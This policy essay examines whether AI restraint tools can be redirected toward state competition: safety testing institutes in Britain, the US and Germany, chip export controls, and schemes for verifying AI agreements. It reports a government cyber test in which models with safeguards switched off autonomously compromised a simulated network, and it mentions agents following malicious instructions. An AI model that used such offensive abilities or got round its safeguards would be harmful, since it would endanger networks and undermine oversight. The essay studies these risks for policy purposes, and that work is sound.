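The dual-use objection stands if governments can easily turn abilities meant to restrain AI to competition. If a funder can pay for abilities that will keep restraining AI, the objection becomes advice about which abilities to build. Testing institutes, chip export controls and methods for checking compliance with agreements all look like tools of restraint. For each, it matters who controls the tool, how hard it would be to redirect, and whether anyone has already redirected it.

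### How the testing institutes changed

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast progress in AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes its work as testing advanced models, doing safety research and sharing what it learned. The tests would cover models' ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons, harms to society such as bias, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The institute would not act as a regulator, decide whether a company could release a model, or certify any model as safe.

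The institute's purpose was mixed from the start. The same document expressed the hope that it would deepen Britain's "stake in this strategically important technology" and lead more people to adopt AI. But the government separated two jobs that an earlier taskforce had combined. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the safety work went to the institute, while the science ministry kept the work of strengthening Britain's own AI abilities.

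In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a team on criminal misuse, a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, and an end to any focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the new name in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee that covers his department.

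Kyle said the institute's work would not change, which was mostly true, since weapons and cyberattacks had been on its list since 2023.

In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. The partnership's announced task was to assess risks, so this interpretation goes beyond the announcement.

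The AI Security Institute's promise to share its work also narrowed, from the world in 2023 to Britain's allies in the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2025). In practice it still publishes a good deal. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and its vice-chair also advises the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute can therefore get its findings to people in power quickly, and they have direct access to the institute.

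The American institute changed more. The Biden administration set it up in the Commerce Department in late 2023 to develop tests and guidance for AI safety. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept testing for cyber and biological dangers, but Lutnick also told it to evaluate the systems of foreign adversaries and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

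That September the centre published a report comparing American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The centre found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions. This was useful to anyone considering the model, and Lutnick also used the report to argue that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. So within two years of its founding, a body set up to make AI safer was using much the same tests to help its government compete. By November 2026 it had also stopped publishing its research.

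### What the British institute learned in December 2026

The British institute's latest cyber test illustrates what a capable government can find out. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a deliberate weak point, but Zero Energy had none, so a model had to find its own way in.

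| OpenAI model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newest model's true success rate on this network is probably above 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed in all twelve runs only about 5% of the time. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its test networks.

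The network was easier to attack than a real one in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, and that a setup mistake gave the models more internal access than the AI Security Institute intended. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. They still show what someone might do with a stolen copy or after getting round the safeguards.

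Because of government expertise, outsiders no longer had to take OpenAI's word that GPT-6.2 Astra merited the company's highest rating for cyber danger. But OpenAI launched the model within days of the institute's test, which ran from 10 to 13 November, and the institute could not have delayed the launch. OpenAI said it had tightened the safeguards for the launch, though nobody has shown that the test was the reason. Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* adds that the institute depends on companies for access, so it has a reason not to criticise them too forcefully.

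### Whether the same knowledge helps attackers

Some parts of a testing institute would be much more useful to an attacker than others:

| What the institute has | Its use in restraint | Its possible use in attack |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Warning organisations and checking companies' claims | Choosing which model to use |
| A realistic test network | Measuring dangerous abilities | Training and comparing hacking systems |
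| Models without safeguards | Finding out what a determined criminal could do | Running real operations |
| Specialist staff | Designing tests and understanding the results | Working for an intelligence agency |

The parts of the institute's work that outsiders never see would help attackers more than the published results do, and could be redirected to attacks with little effort. One of the institute's closest partners, the NCSC, is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. There is no public evidence that GCHQ has used the institute's work to attack anyone, though there might be none even if it had.

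Criminals have already repurposed similar tools for attacks. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that security testers had designed to find weaknesses in their clients' systems, often running it with cheap open models. They exploited nothing new, but they were faster and more persistent, and their targets were organisations that had neglected the basics.

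*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that one of the agency's senior officials thinks AI helps attackers more for now, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. A hospital has to check that a repair won't break its equipment, while a criminal can just experiment. But *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. Finding a flaw restrains attackers only once somebody repairs it, so a government that wants its testers to reduce risk also has to pay for repairs.

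### Germany's new institute

Germany is starting with the focus on security that Britain adopted later. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI Safety and Security Institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, but the government has since promised a broader remit and has not set its limits. The first phase, in Berlin, draws on staff from the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency.

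The government says the institute will not regulate anybody, but both agencies that supply its staff have enforcement powers. A company might fear that the Network Agency would use information the company had shared voluntarily to ask the European Commission to act against it. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest giving the two agencies only general findings that don't identify a developer. Companies would probably share more under that rule, but regulators with the power to stop a dangerous model might not hear about the danger from the institute that found it.

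They also suggest making the institute a federally owned company. It could then hire quickly and, if the law allowed, pay more than the civil service does, as the British institute can with its £66 million a year. This would do little to stop redirection, because the government would appoint the director and could issue instructions. The promise not to regulate protects companies from the institute, but it doesn't do much to stop redirection either, because an institute with no regulatory powers can still work for an intelligence service.

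Britain faces a similar choice. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. If ministers gave the institute the power to block releases, it could restrain companies directly, but companies might share fewer models with it before launch unless the law also required them to.

### Export controls on chips

Export controls don't depend on companies' goodwill. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, most of them designed by American companies. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences, which it would normally refuse, for selling the most powerful AI chips and much chipmaking equipment to China. It said the aim was to hold back China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. But the controls were also a move in a race from the beginning. A few weeks before they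 were introduced, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

Export controls on chips probably don't slow AI development worldwide. Chipmakers have had more orders for their best chips than they can fill, so a chip that a Chinese developer can't buy tends to go to someone else. The controls could still reduce risk if the leading country used its larger lead to be careful. Aschenbrenner hoped it would, but Rendall and colleagues doubt it.

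The controls have clearly hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. DeepSeek's success in building an excellent model is weaker evidence against the controls than critics suggest, because it trained the model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay just inside the 2022 limits and could sell legally until the government tightened the rules a year later. Smuggling is a more serious weakness of the controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because nobody tracks where the chips go.

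Even controls without any leaks would delay a rival rather than stop it. Suppose one country has a fifth of another's computing power, and better methods cut the computing needed for any given result to a third each year. It can then match its rival's current model after

$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 3} \approx 1.5 \text{ years}$$

A delay like that is worth having only if somebody uses it to make AI safer.

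China responded by trying to rely less on American chips. In 2024 it set up a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its chip industry, and it has pressed its companies to buy Chinese chips. It had wanted an independent chip industry long before 2022, so the controls sped up this policy rather than caused it. China also retaliated, first with limits on exports of gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers use, and in October 2025 with much wider controls on rare earths.

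The US president can change most of these controls without asking Congress, which has made them easy to redirect. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for licences. That autumn the United States suspended one of its newer export rules for a year as part of a truce in which China also suspended its rare earth controls. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25%. These payments don't reduce the security risk of selling the chips to a rival. Officials had justified the controls on security grounds, but within three years the government was using them to raise money and bargain over trade.

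### Checking an AI agreement

Two governments might agree, for example, that neither will train a model above a certain size until both have seen its safety tests. Winter and Bullock think stricter measures, such as a treaty banning frontier AI development, have no realistic chance in the near future. But governments could develop ways of checking compliance with an agreement before they want one, just as Winter and Bullock recommend that they prepare to regulate.

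Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could check a rule about large training runs (Chinchilla is a language model). The scheme has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps records of its training runs, so that it can later prove to an inspector which run produced the snapshot.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

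Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a forbidden run uses a share $f$ of a country's declared chips, and inspectors pick $n$ of them at random, the chance that they pick at least one from that run is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 5% of the declared chips were used in the forbidden run, inspectors who check 60 declared chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used. But if the country trains the model only on chips it never declared, they have no chance of catching it, however many declared chips they check. The third part of the scheme is therefore essential, and the smuggling figures show that governments are far from having it.

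*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely separate verification methods. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through programmes for whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. Baker and colleagues think the methods could eventually let states check each other's compliance, but some of the technology doesn't exist yet and some has never faced a serious attempt to break it. They also warn that the technology needs protection against abuse. For example, spies could exploit a device that lets inspectors monitor a data centre.

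Governments could more quickly prepare methods that don't require new chips, such as training inspectors, protecting whistleblowers and estimating a data centre's size from its electricity use. On their own, these methods would miss a lot because they can't show what the chips are computing.

Rivalry has already damaged trust in the technical methods a treaty would need. In 2025, members of the US Congress proposed that exported AI chips should be able to report their location, to catch smugglers. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a "backdoor", citing the American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that they did. A treaty would need much the same location checks, but China now has a reason to see them as a tool the United States could use against it.

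### Why a state might want its rival to be able to check

A government usually wants better spies than its rival has, but under an agreement it can benefit from being watched, because a rival that can't check a promise may not believe it. In one version of Katzke and Futerman's example, a state should hold back only when it is more than 50% sure that the other will. Suppose the United States holds back, but China can't check and is only 40% sure, so it races. If better inspection raises China's confidence to 70%, China holds back too, and the United States is safer. The Cold War treaties that protected each side's spy satellites from interference rested on similar reasoning.

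This holds only for a government that means to keep its promise, since one that plans to cheat would prefer incompetent inspectors. Offering to help a rival build its inspection abilities is therefore some evidence of good intentions.

Inspections can be misused for spying, though. In the 1990s American intelligence used the work of United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq as cover for listening to the Iraqi government's communications. When this came out in 1999 it discredited the inspectors, and the UN replaced their organisation that December. An AI inspectorate would be just as tempting to misuse, since a list of data centres could also be used to choose targets.

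### What makes a capacity hard to redirect

A legal mandate would have helped the British institute keep its original purpose. Kyle could rename it and drop its work on bias without a vote in Parliament. Germany hasn't settled its institute's legal form, so it could still write the mandate into law. A government with a majority could later change that law, but would have to do so in public.

Publication also makes redirection easier to notice. Readers of the British institute's papers can see which models it tests and what it looks for, and would notice if the papers stopped, as they did in the United States. But an institute that tests whether models can help make bioweapons has to keep some results secret, so at least one outside body, such as a parliamentary committee with security clearance, would have to see the unpublished work.

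Shared control can prevent misuse, but it can also prevent proper use. Suppose a powerful tool, such as a switch that shuts down data centres, needs the consent of one or more authorities. Each would wrongly agree to misuse it 20% of the time and rightly agree to a justified use 90% of the time. If they decide independently, the rule for combining their votes makes a large difference:

| Who must agree | Chance of misuse | Chance of justified use |
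|---|---|---|
| One authority alone | 20% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 97% |
| All three | 0.8% | 73% |

With these invented numbers, the middle rule does better than a single authority on both counts. The gain depends on the three deciding independently. If one leader appoints all three, they may agree every time he asks, and the chance of misuse rises back towards 20%. American export controls are close to the first row, since one president can tighten them, loosen them or sell exceptions.

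Building tools that can do only one thing also helps. An inspection device that reports only whether a training run exceeded the agreed size gives an intelligence service little to steal. It would have to be simple enough for both sides' engineers to take apart and check, and nobody has yet built one that two hostile governments would trust.

None of this binds the people involved. An engineer who spends three years testing whether models can break into networks can join an intelligence agency the following week.
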